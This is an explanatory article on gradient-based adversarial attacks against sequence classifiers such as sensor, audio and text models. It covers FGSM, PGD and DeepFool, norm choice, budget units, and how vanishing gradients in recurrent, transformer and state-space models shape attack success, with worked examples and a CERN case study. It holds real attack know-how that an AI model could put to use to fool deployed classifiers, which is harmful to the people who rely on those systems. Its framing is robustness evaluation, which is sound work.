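# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on sequence classifiers: how perturbation budget, step size and iterations affect attack success

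## What an adversarial attack on a sequence classifier is

A sequence classifier is a model that assigns one label to an ordered input, such as a heart trace, a stretch of audio or a sentence. An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to the input that makes the label wrong. A gradient-based attack uses the classifier's derivatives, which measure how its output responds to a small change in each element of the input. Engineers attack their own models this way to learn how much disturbance the models tolerate.

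A network might take T readings from a one-channel sensor, x = (x₁, …, x_T), and label the recording "normal" or "fault". CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, uses a similar network to help align a bent crystal that steers stray particles out of the beam. Operators rotate the crystal, and the network labels windows of up to 630 readings from two beam-loss monitors to show when the crystal is aligned. A false "aligned" label could end a scan early, with the crystal at a poor angle. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) attacked the network to measure its robustness to noise.

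Most such classifiers belong to one of three families. A recurrent network processes the readings in order and updates a vector, called the hidden state, from each new reading and the previous state, as *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) describes. A convolutional network, like CERN's, slides short filters along the recording to detect local patterns. A transformer uses self-attention, which links every position in the sequence directly to every other and, according to *TinyDéjàVu* (2025), captures long-range interactions. No family performs best on every dataset, according to *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026).

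The basic definitions hardly depend on the architecture. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* that the simplest gradient attack works on a recurrent network as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Text needs its own methods because words, unlike sensor readings, are not continuous.

### Adversarial examples and white-box access

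An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it is close, by some stated measure of distance, to an original that the model classifies correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the idea for image classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes the search for such inputs as an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the trained model's input but not its training.

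A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. NIST's definition is broader and includes knowledge of the training data. Few real attackers know this much, and NIST acknowledges that the assumption is very strong, but evaluators make it to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that such an attacker can still train a substitute model from those outputs, attack the substitute, and use the result against the original model.

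Carlini and Wagner study targeted attacks, which try to make the classifier output one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. If the only classes are "normal" and "fault", targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because each input has only one wrong class.

### Measuring the change

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered recording and the original. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for turning T separate changes into one number:

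- The L0 norm counts the readings that differ at all.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single reading.

Suppose a sequence has T = 100 readings and the attacker shifts ten of them by 0.2 each. The L0 norm is 10, the L2 norm about 0.63 and the L∞ norm 0.2. If the attacker shifts all hundred readings by 0.2, the L0 norm rises to 100 and the L2 norm to 2, while the L∞ norm stays at 0.2.

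The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use. It is hard to interpret without its norm and units. An L∞ budget of 0.2 lets the attacker change every reading by up to 0.2 at once, and whether that distortion is slight or severe depends on the scale of the recording.

### Two forms of the problem

One way to pose the attacker's problem fixes the budget in advance and asks for the most damaging change within it:

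maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, which training reduces. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this form to treat earlier attacks as better or worse attempts at the same maximisation. A high loss is only a proxy for the attacker's real aim of changing the predicted label, since the loss can rise a good deal before that label changes.

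The alternative is to leave the budget open and look for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the model's label for x + δ is not y

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* posed the problem this way, with the L2 norm and a chosen target class. An attack that tries to solve it is called a minimum-norm attack. Such attacks generally cannot find an exact solution because a neural network is not a convex function, so the search can return a change that succeeds but is not the smallest.

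Two scores summarise an attack on a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that become wrong under attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, relate robust accuracy to the smallest-change form by expressing it as the share of inputs whose smallest label-changing perturbation is larger than the budget ε. Knowing that smallest perturbation for each input is therefore enough to calculate robust accuracy at every budget.

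Suppose a model is tested on five recordings. It already mislabels one, which therefore needs a change of 0, and the other four need changes of 0.05, 0.12, 0.3 and 0.6 to be mislabeled. At ε = 0.2, the model still labels only the last two correctly, so robust accuracy is two out of five, or 40 percent. The attack success rate is two out of four, or 50 percent, because it excludes the recording the model mislabeled before the attack.

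Real attacks only approximate these figures. The change an attack finds is at least as large as the smallest one that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Fink and colleagues call gradient-based attacks sound but incomplete, meaning that any adversarial example the attacks find is real, but they can miss others because they search only in the directions the gradient gives.

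### One step and many steps: FGSM and PGD

The input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry for each reading. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that reading increases, with the weights held fixed. The attacker computes the gradient using backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, but differentiates with respect to the input instead of the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

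x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack raises each reading by ε if the gradient of the loss with respect to that reading is positive, and lowers it by ε if the gradient is negative. A reading with a slight influence on the loss therefore moves as far as one with a large influence. This makes sense under an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each reading separately.

FGSM needs only one gradient per input, whereas the 2013 approach ran a whole optimisation for each. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. For a linear model like this one, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the same L∞ budget raises the loss further.

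Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with several smaller ones. Its main settings are the budget ε, the step size α and the number of iterations K. Under an L∞ budget, it runs as follows.

1. Start at the original recording, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every reading by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
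4. If a reading is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the budget.
5. Return to instruction 2 until K iterations are complete.

As a formula, with Π for the return to the budget in instruction 4:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)))

If a reading starts at 1.00, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, and its gradient stays positive, the first four steps raise it to 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20. A fifth step would raise it to 1.25, but the projection returns it to 1.20. If the gradient later turns negative, the reading can decrease again.

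Names for these attacks vary between papers. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses "PGD" only for the version with a random start and "BIM" (basic iterative method) for the version that starts at the original input. Baronov and colleagues call the latter iterative FGSM. FGSM is the special case with K = 1, α = ε and no random start. Each iteration requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a run of 40 iterations takes about 40 times as much computation as FGSM.

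### How large a budget should the attack need?

The margin, m(x), gives a rough answer. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, where the scores are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The model classifies x correctly while the margin is positive, so the attacker has to make it negative.

Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. For a small perturbation, calculus gives

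m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Tδ_T

Under an L∞ budget each δₜ lies between −ε and ε. The lowest value that the term gₜδₜ can take is therefore −ε|gₜ|, which the attacker reaches by moving reading t a distance ε against the sign of gₜ. Because the budget limits each reading separately, the attacker can do this for all of them at once. The margin then falls by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_T|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁, and the margin reaches zero when

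ε ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖₁

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use this ratio in *DeepFool*, a minimum-norm attack. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the counterpart for the loss, which rises by about ε times the L1 norm of its gradient. The FGSM perturbation is the change that gives this estimate. The L1 norm appears because it is the dual of the L∞ norm (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), and an L2 budget would use the L2 norm of the gradient instead. With two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls.

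If the margin is 1 and every reading has a gradient of size 0.05, the gradient's L1 norm is 5 when T = 100, and the attack needs ε of about 0.2. When T = 24, the L1 norm is only 1.2, and the attack needs ε of about 0.83. No single reading matters much in either case, but the longer recording is easier to attack because the attack can change more readings. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) also found short series harder to fool in their tests on sensor and other time series, reported in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*.

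Random noise of the same size shifts the margin far less. If each of the 100 readings moves up or down by 0.2 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically shifts by about 0.1 instead of 1. A model can therefore tolerate sensor noise of a given amplitude and still fail under an attack of the same amplitude.

The comparison between 100 readings and 24 probably exaggerates the effect of length, because it holds the gradient per reading constant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in standard convolutional and fully connected networks, before training, the gradient at each input element is proportional to one over the square root of the input's length. The L1 norm then grows with the square root of the length. They found the same pattern after training, on images enlarged to several sizes. If it carries over to the sensor example, a network for 24 readings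 would have a gradient of about 0.10 per reading and would need ε of about 0.41. The shorter recording would still be harder to attack, but by a factor of about two instead of four. The comparison also idealises by assuming equal gradients at every reading; in recurrent networks, for example, gradients can fade over time.

With more than two classes, the rival class with the highest score is not always the easiest to reach. If one rival trails by 1 with a gradient norm of 5, and another trails by 1.5 with a norm of 10, the estimated distances are 1/5 = 0.2 and 1.5/10 = 0.15, so the second is easier to reach. DeepFool computes this ratio for every rival and moves the input toward the class with the smallest one.

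### When the gradient changes within the budget

The estimate assumes that the gradient at the original recording stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. This is true for a linear model but not necessarily for a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the output bends markedly more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found more support for the linear approximation. Across image networks that they attacked with a budget of 0.5 percent of the pixel range, the average gradient norm predicted vulnerability very closely. The findings are compatible because a gradient can be a good guide to which networks are fragile on average, at small budgets, but a poor guide to the exact ε needed for one input.

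In a made-up variant of this example, the 100 readings, the margin of 1 and the gradient of 0.05 stay the same, but half of the readings turn: once such a reading has moved by 0.05, pushing it further raises the margin again at the same rate. The estimated budget is still 0.2, because the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect the turn. FGSM fails at ε = 0.2 and at any larger budget. Beyond 0.05, the 50 turning readings raise the margin as fast as the 50 steady ones lower it, so the margin never drops below 0.75. PGD with a small step size recomputes the gradient at each iteration, so it keeps the turning readings near 0.05, pushes the steady ones to the edge of the budget, and succeeds at ε of about 0.35.

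Something similar happens in real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that on some image datasets FGSM failed to fool the model on some inputs even with a very large ε. Their own attack recomputes the gradient after each move, as PGD does. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the resulting perturbations resembled the initial gradient less as the budget grew.

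## Computing gradients through recurrent and other sequence models

FGSM and PGD follow the input gradient, so their success depends on its quality. In a recurrent network, the gradient for each reading passes back through every time step between the output and that reading, and it usually shrinks on the way. The attack can therefore mainly change the last part of a recording and leave the rest almost unchanged.

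### Unfolding a recurrent network

A recurrent network's graph contains a loop because the hidden state at one time step feeds into the next. Backpropagation uses the chain rule, which needs a graph without loops. The standard solution for attacks comes from Papernot and colleagues, who borrowed unfolding, which researchers had used in training since the late 1980s.

To unfold the network, the attacker writes out one copy of it for each time step. All copies share the same weights, and each passes its hidden state to the next. For a recording of four readings, with φ as the update rule, this gives

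h₁ = φ(h₀, x₁), h₂ = φ(h₁, x₂), h₃ = φ(h₂, x₃), h₄ = φ(h₃, x₄)

The result is an ordinary feed-forward network with one layer per reading. If the classifier computes its score s from the last state, the derivative with respect to the first reading is

∂s/∂x₁ = ∂s/∂h₄ · ∂h₄/∂h₃ · ∂h₃/∂h₂ · ∂h₂/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂x₁

For the last reading, x₄, the product has only two factors, ∂s/∂h₄ and ∂h₄/∂x₄. Each step further back in time adds one more.

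For recurrent networks that produce an output at every time step, Papernot and colleagues collect the derivatives in a matrix called the Jacobian, whose entry J[i, j] is the derivative of output step j with respect to input step i. They tested this approach on a small network trained on synthetic ten-step sequences, in which each output depended on the input one or two steps earlier. To alter the outputs at steps 5 and 8, they looked for inputs with a large Jacobian entry for the chosen output and small entries for the others. The important changes were to one value at step 4 and one at step 6.

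An attack on a classifier needs only the derivatives of one number, such as the loss or the margin, rather than the full Jacobian. A single backward pass gives these derivatives for every position at once. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the same method on large language models, where the full Jacobian would take one backward pass for each component of the hidden state.

Papernot and colleagues also differentiate the raw scores, or logits, instead of the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them. The predicted label is the same, because the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. The gradients are more stable, because the probabilities barely change when one score is far above the others, whereas the raw scores have no such flat region. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the margin between the two scores is p(1 − p).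 At a margin of 20, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and in 32-bit arithmetic p rounds to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is zero.

### A network with one hidden unit

The simplest recurrent network has a single hidden unit:

hₜ = tanh(w·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ)

The slope of the tanh function at output h is 1 − h², so each backward step multiplies the gradient by w(1 − hₜ²). If w = 1 and the state stays near 0.32, this factor is about 0.9. A reading 100 steps before the end then has 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, times the influence of the last reading. This ratio is very sensitive to the factor, and would be about 0.37 if the factor were 0.99.

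In a larger network, each factor is a matrix, the product of the tanh slopes and the recurrent weights. Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, argue that the product of these factors must tend to zero because the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, and they call vanishing gradients an inherent problem of recurrent networks. Their bound leaves out the recurrent weights, which can offset the slopes if the weights are large enough, so vanishing is common in these networks but not inevitable.

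### What a fading gradient does to the attack

PGD under an L2 budget usually moves the input along the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length. If each backward step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the last ten readings of a long recording account for 88 percent of the squared length of that move, and the last twenty account for more than 98 percent.

A sign step moves early and late readings by the same amount. In the one-unit network, it also moves each reading in the right direction, as long as the computer can represent the gradient. However, 0.9ⁿ rounds to zero after roughly 1,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic and about 160 in 16-bit arithmetic. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not change readings whose gradients have rounded to zero. In larger networks, the sign can become unreliable much sooner. The gradient with respect to an early reading is a sum over many paths, and when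 positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, rounding error can determine the sign. A tiny gradient can also change sign once the attack has moved the later readings.

How much this weakens the attack depends on the sum of the gradients, because under an L∞ budget the margin falls by about ε times that sum. Suppose the last reading has a gradient of 0.05 and the factor is again 0.9. The sum is 0.46 for 24 readings and 0.50 for 100, and it never exceeds 0.50 however long the recording is. For a margin of 1, the attack needs an ε of about 2.2 with 24 readings and 2.0 with 100. In the earlier example, where all 100 readings had a gradient of 0.05, the attack needed an ε of only 0.2.

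Gong and Poellabauer expect long audio clips to be easy to attack because small changes to many samples add up, which they call the accumulation effect. This effect doesn't apply to a recurrent network whose gradient vanishes.

In the one-unit example, an attack that skips the first 76 of 100 readings loses only about 8 percent of its effect, because the network is insensitive to small changes in those readings. An attack can lose more when the network's label depends on early readings even though the gradient there is close to zero. This can happen because the gradient measures only the response to a very small change, and a unit on the flat part of its curve may still respond to a larger one.

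### Evidence from LSTMs

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are recurrent networks with a memory cell, which their designers added to reduce vanishing gradients in training. A "forget gate", a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the cell's content passes to the next time step. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) derived how the input gradient passes back through an LSTM and concluded that the forget gate controls how much of that gradient survives.

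They then trained LSTMs on synthetic recordings of 100 time steps, in which a block of shifted values marked the class and everything else was noise. With the block in steps 30 to 70, the LSTM classified 98.6 percent of recordings correctly, but the similarity between the gradient and the block, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.000. The network evidently used the middle readings, although its gradient hardly reflected them. With the block in the last 30 steps, the similarity was 0.019. With the block in the first 30 steps, accuracy was only 53 percent, close to chance, so the gradient there may have been small because the network had not learned to use those readings.

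Ismail and colleagues found a similar result with brain scans. They trained an LSTM to identify the task a person was performing from scans that ended with a rest period. More than 70 percent of the features with the largest gradients came from the rest period, which carried no information about the task. Deleting the top 10 percent of features by LSTM gradient cut the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while deleting the features that a modified network ranked highest cut it by 6 percent. An LSTM's largest gradients can therefore fall in an uninformative part of a recording. The result doesn't prove that a small perturbation of the modified network's top features would have worked, because deletion is a much bigger change than most perturbation budgets allow.

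Gong and Poellabauer encountered vanishing gradients when they attacked a speech classifier they call WaveRNN. Its input is six seconds of raw audio, or 96,000 samples, which an LSTM layer processes in 150 frames of 40 milliseconds each. The gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples, so it had faded within about 56 frames of the end of the clip.

To get around the fading gradient, Gong and Poellabauer built a second model, WaveCNN, and computed the attack on it. WaveCNN has the same early layers as WaveRNN but uses convolutional layers in place of the LSTM, and its gradient covered the whole clip. They applied FGSM twice to WaveCNN and gave the altered audio to both models. On a task of telling sad speech from angry speech, with ε = 0.015 and audio scaled to between 0 and 1, WaveRNN's error rate rose from 16 to 48 percent, close to the 50 percent of random guessing. WaveCNN's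 rose from 15 to 42.5 percent. WaveRNN also had the higher error rate under attack when the task was to recognise the speaker's gender or identity. Gong and Poellabauer suspect that the shared early layers helped the attack transfer. They did not attack WaveRNN directly, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the fading gradient would have weakened that attack.

Changing the model's output stage can also shorten the gradient's path. The LSTM in Papernot and colleagues' film-review experiment averages its states over time before it classifies, which gives every word a short route to the output. In the one-unit example with 100 readings, averaging would spread the gradient almost evenly over the recording, except for the last few readings, where it would be smaller. The sum of the gradient over all readings would fall slightly, from 10 to 9.1 times the last reading's gradient without averaging.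 An attacker with an L∞ budget therefore could not change the output any more than before, but the attack would no longer depend on the end of the recording.

In Ismail and colleagues' tests with a single block, averaging raised the similarity between gradient and block to between 0.007 and 0.038, and self-attention over the hidden states raised it to nearly 0.05. Their design, input-cell attention, reached the highest similarity, 0.10 to 0.12. It feeds the LSTM a weighted mixture of all the readings so far, which creates a direct path from the output to each reading. A bidirectional LSTM, which also processes the sequence in reverse, did no better than an ordinary one.

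How gradient size varies across time steps depends on training as well as architecture. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the synthetic experiment and found the usual bias toward late time steps in a conventionally trained LSTM, but not in one trained with a procedure meant to make its gradients more informative. An evaluator should therefore plot the average gradient size at each time step before attacking.

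### Perturbing a sequence as it arrives

Backpropagation through an unfolded network needs the complete recording. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid this by treating the attack as a control problem. The hidden state is the system to steer, and the perturbation is the steering signal. They choose a function V(h) that is larger the further the hidden state is from the region for the correct class. As each reading arrives, the attacker computes how a change to it would alter the next state, and how that would alter V. The perturbation is

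dₜ = α · sign(∂V/∂h · ∂hₜ₊₁/∂xₜ)

where hₜ₊₁ is, in their notation, the state that follows reading xₜ. The calculation uses only the current reading and the current state. Its cost per reading is constant, so the total grows linearly with the length of the sequence. An ordinary gradient also takes time proportional to the length, but PGD needs one for every iteration and can't begin until the recording is complete. The control method makes a single pass and could, in principle, alter live speech.

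It also avoids the long product of factors, because it never differentiates through more than one step. However, it ignores how a push affects later steps. Suppose the one-unit network has a negative recurrent weight, so that each step multiplies a change in the state by −0.9. If the attacker pushes the state upward at every step, each push partly cancels the one before, and over a long recording the total effect is about half that of a single push. Alternating upward and downward pushes would have ten times the effect of a single push. Deka and colleagues compared their rule's perturbation with one that optimal-control software had computed over a whole sequence. On the one input they show, from a toy task, the two perturbations changed sign at about the same times and both fooled the network.

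Deka and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the attacked network's hidden state moves steadily further from its normal course. For the one-unit network, the main condition amounts to w(1 − h²) > 1. This is the opposite of the vanishing case, and a tanh unit can't satisfy it over its whole range, because its slope falls toward zero as the unit saturates. Another condition is that the input can always push the state further in the direction it has already moved. They call this condition mild when the input has as many values as the hidden state, but in all four of their experiments the hidden state was larger.

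These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the attack often worked anyway. One of the four networks identified human activities from nine motion-sensor signals. When each value could change by at most 0.15, a slower variant of the attack succeeded on 85 to 100 percent of recordings for five of the activities, but on only 21 percent for lying down. Deka and colleagues did not compare their method with PGD, so it is unclear how much effectiveness the method loses in exchange for speed.

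### Convolutional networks, transformers and state-space models

In a convolutional network, the number of layers between a reading and the output doesn't depend on the length of the recording, so the gradient need not fade with time. Pooling, which condenses the filter outputs, determines how the gradient is distributed across positions. Average pooling over the whole recording gives every position an equal share. Max pooling keeps only the largest value and passes the gradient back to the position that produced it. The other positions receive zero until the perturbation makes one of them the largest, so the gradient can change abruptly from one iteration to the next.

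CERN's convolutional classifier labels overlapping windows of a recording, so a single reading appears in many windows at different positions. Fink and colleagues therefore optimised one perturbation of the recording to make the classifier mislabel as many consecutive windows as possible. They expected that a perturbation could stop working as the window moved if the perturbation exploited features of the network that depend on exact position. In their experiments, the attack still produced smooth runs of wrong labels.

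In a transformer, how the gradient is distributed across input tokens (words or pieces of words) depends on which positions self-attention can link. Many language models use a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The first token then has far more paths to the output than later tokens do. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, give the last token a direct path. The tokens in between have fewer paths than the first token and lack the last token's direct one.

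Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the effect of the causal mask for an untrained network in which each position averages everything up to that point. With one layer and no residual connections, all positions influence the last one equally. With two layers, the influence of a position a fraction x of the way through the text is ln(1/x), which is 4.6 at x = 0.01 and 0.7 halfway through. Chowdhury also measured the gradient in Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers, over texts of 2,048 tokens. It was largest at the two ends and smallest in the middle, both before and after training. Training added sharp spikes, which lined up with document boundaries when Chowdhury joined several excerpts.

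Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, found broad, often U-shaped position-bias profiles across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Chowdhury calls their explanation partly circular because it relies on quantities measured in trained networks. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's formulas cover only the special case in which every layer mixes attention and residual input in the same proportion. Whichever explanation is right, an attacker can expect tokens in the middle of the input to have weak influence. Both papers are about language models that predict the next token. A classifier that takes its label from the last position of such a model would probably have the same profile, but a transformer without a causal mask may not.

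State-space models are closer to recurrent networks. They update their hidden state by a linear rule, roughly hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, so the factor for each backward step is A. In Mamba, a widely used design, the coefficients vary with the input. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that if the entries of A lie between 0 and 1, an input's influence on a layer's output decays exponentially with distance. They measured this decay in Mamba models of several sizes, before and during training. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that a Mamba model favours early items as well as late ones, but it measured recall, not gradients.

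The decay has a visible effect on classification. Wang and colleagues fed small images to several models as sequences of 1,024 pixels and added random noise to 32 of them:

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Noise in the first 32 pixels | Noise in the last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Mamba's accuracy fell almost to chance (10 percent) when the noise was at the end of the input. The transformer was more sensitive to noise at the beginning. Wang and colleagues call this an adversarial attack, but they didn't use gradients to choose the noise. A gradient-based attack on the same pixels could reduce accuracy further.

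Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, did use gradients, running ten iterations of PGD on five kinds of state-space classifier, again with images as sequences of 1,024 pixels. With an L∞ budget of 0.031, the attack cut the accuracy of ordinarily trained models from between 70 and 79 percent on clean images to below 0.5 percent, so the fading gradient evidently did not protect them.

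Qi and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how far a perturbation shifts the output of such a model, and note that with fixed coefficients this bound rises with sequence length. If A's entries are below 1 in magnitude, however, each additional step contributes less than the one before, so the bound levels off, like the sum of gradients in the one-unit network. The bound also depends on the perturbation's average over all readings, so it is zero for an attack whose upward and downward changes cancel out.

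PGD was less reliable on the simpler task of recognising handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Mamba's robust accuracy was 19 percent against PGD but zero against AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks.

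## Choosing the norm and size of the perturbation budget

An evaluator has to state the norm and units of the perturbation budget, which time steps the attack may alter, and any further condition on the altered recording, such as smoothness. Any of these choices can affect the result as much as changing ε.

### Choosing a norm

An L∞ budget suits disturbances that change every reading by a limited amount, such as sensor noise or rounding. An L0 budget suits a fault or an intruder that can badly corrupt a few readings. An L2 budget limits the total energy of the change but lets the attacker concentrate that energy where the classifier is most sensitive.

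The norm also determines which small step raises the loss most. Under an L∞ budget it is the sign step of FGSM, and under an L2 budget it is the rescaled gradient. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* that, as long as the loss is close to linear, the rescaled gradient raises it more than a sign step of the same L2 size.

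Suppose a recording has 100 readings, and the loss gradient is 0.3 at ten of them and 0.01 at the other ninety. A change of L2 size 1 raises the loss by about 0.95 if it follows the gradient, but by only 0.39 if it follows the gradient's signs. If each reading can instead change by at most 0.1, the sign step is better, raising the loss by 0.39 compared with 0.30 for the gradient step. A comparison of two attacks can therefore favour either one, depending on the norm the evaluator holds fixed.

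Converting between the two norms is simple when the attack changes every reading by the full amount. If all T readings move by ε, the L2 size is the square root of T × ε², which is

‖δ‖₂ = ε√T

An L∞ budget of ε = 0.2 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 2 on a recording of 100 readings and up to 20 on one of 10,000. An L2 budget of 2 allows an average change of about 0.2 per reading on the short recording but only 0.02 on the long one. Applying the same L2 budget to datasets of different lengths therefore restricts the attacker much more on the long recordings.

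All these norms compare each reading with the one at the same time step, so they treat small shifts in time as large changes. If a single spike of height 2 arrives one step late, the L∞ norm of the difference is 2 and the L2 norm is about 2.8, although the shape is identical. Dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to align two recordings before comparing them, gives a distance of 0. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) argues that the usual added perturbations may not suit all time series, and proposes editing the timing of pen strokes instead.

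### Units and normalisation

Most classifiers receive standardised readings, z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation. A change of ε in z is a change of εσ in the original units, so ε = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. If the software instead scales each channel to run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 means a tenth of the channel's range. If that range spans six standard deviations, the same ε allows a change six times as large.

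When channels have different standard deviations, a single ε can't allow equal changes in both raw units and standard deviations. Suppose a machine's temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and its pressure has one of 0.2 bar. On standardised data, ε = 0.1 allows changes of 0.5 °C and 0.02 bar. On raw data, it allows changes of 0.1 °C and 0.1 bar, which are 0.02 and 0.5 standard deviations, so the attack can change pressure 25 times as much as temperature, measured in standard deviations.

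Fink and colleagues give each of CERN's two beam-loss monitors its own budget, which they derive from the standard deviation of its electronic noise. They also add a disturbance that the channels share, because both monitors respond to fluctuations in the same beam. The change to channel c at time t is

δₜ,c = ε_com,c · uₜ + ε_ind,c · vₜ,c

where uₜ is common to both channels, vₜ,c is specific to one, and both lie between −1 and 1. If ε_com is 0.3 and ε_ind is 0.1 for both channels, either reading can move by up to 0.4. They can't move by 0.4 in opposite directions, however, because their changes can differ by at most 0.2. This matters for the crystal classifier. When the crystal is aligned, losses typically fall at the crystal's monitor and peak at the absorber's. A plain L∞ budget of 0.4 would let an attack imitate that pattern much more directly.

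Normalising each window separately causes a subtler problem. CERN's software subtracts the window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and fills any unused places at the start with zeros. Every real input therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 outside the padding. If an attack adds 0.1 to every normalised reading, the mean becomes 0.1, and no recording from the monitors could produce that input. Fink and colleagues prove that attacks on the normalised values can create such infeasible inputs. They avoid the problem by placing the normalisation and padding inside the differentiable model, so the attack perturbs the raw signal and the gradient passes back through the preprocessing.

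Per-window normalisation also gives ε a different physical size in each window. A budget of 0.1 is 0.05 units in a quiet window with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2 units in a busy window with a standard deviation of 20. A budget fixed at 0.2 physical units is instead 0.4 standard deviations in the quiet window but only 0.01 in the busy one.

Some attacks set the limit as a percentage of each reading. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* allows a change of 10 percent of the value at each time step. The budget therefore depends on where the scale's zero is. At room temperature, 10 percent is 2 degrees on the Celsius scale and 29 on the Kelvin scale, and a reading of zero can't change at all. Wang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *TSFool*, instead divide the change by the spread between the smallest and largest values in the dataset at each time step, because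 time series often have large values within a narrow range. For temperatures that vary between 290 and 300 kelvin, a change of 1 kelvin is 0.3 percent of the value but 10 percent of the spread.

### How many time steps may change

The size of a change and the number of time steps it affects can be limited separately, although a single ε can obscure this. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes one-frame attacks, which alter one time step, from multi-frame attacks, which can alter several or all. A frame is the whole input at one time step, such as a set of sensor values or the vector that represents a word. Both kinds of attack have the same budget ε for each frame they alter.

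One-frame changes are only some of the changes that a multi-frame attack may make. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that a model that resists all multi-frame attacks around an input also resists all one-frame attacks there, but that resistance to one-frame attacks does not guarantee resistance to multi-frame ones. They developed their method because earlier guarantees for recurrent networks covered only one-frame attacks.

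The difference can be very large. In the earlier example with a margin of 1 and a gradient of 0.05 at each of 100 readings, an attack on k readings lowers the margin by 0.05kε. The amplitude it needs is therefore 20/k:

| Readings changed | ε needed | L2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 |

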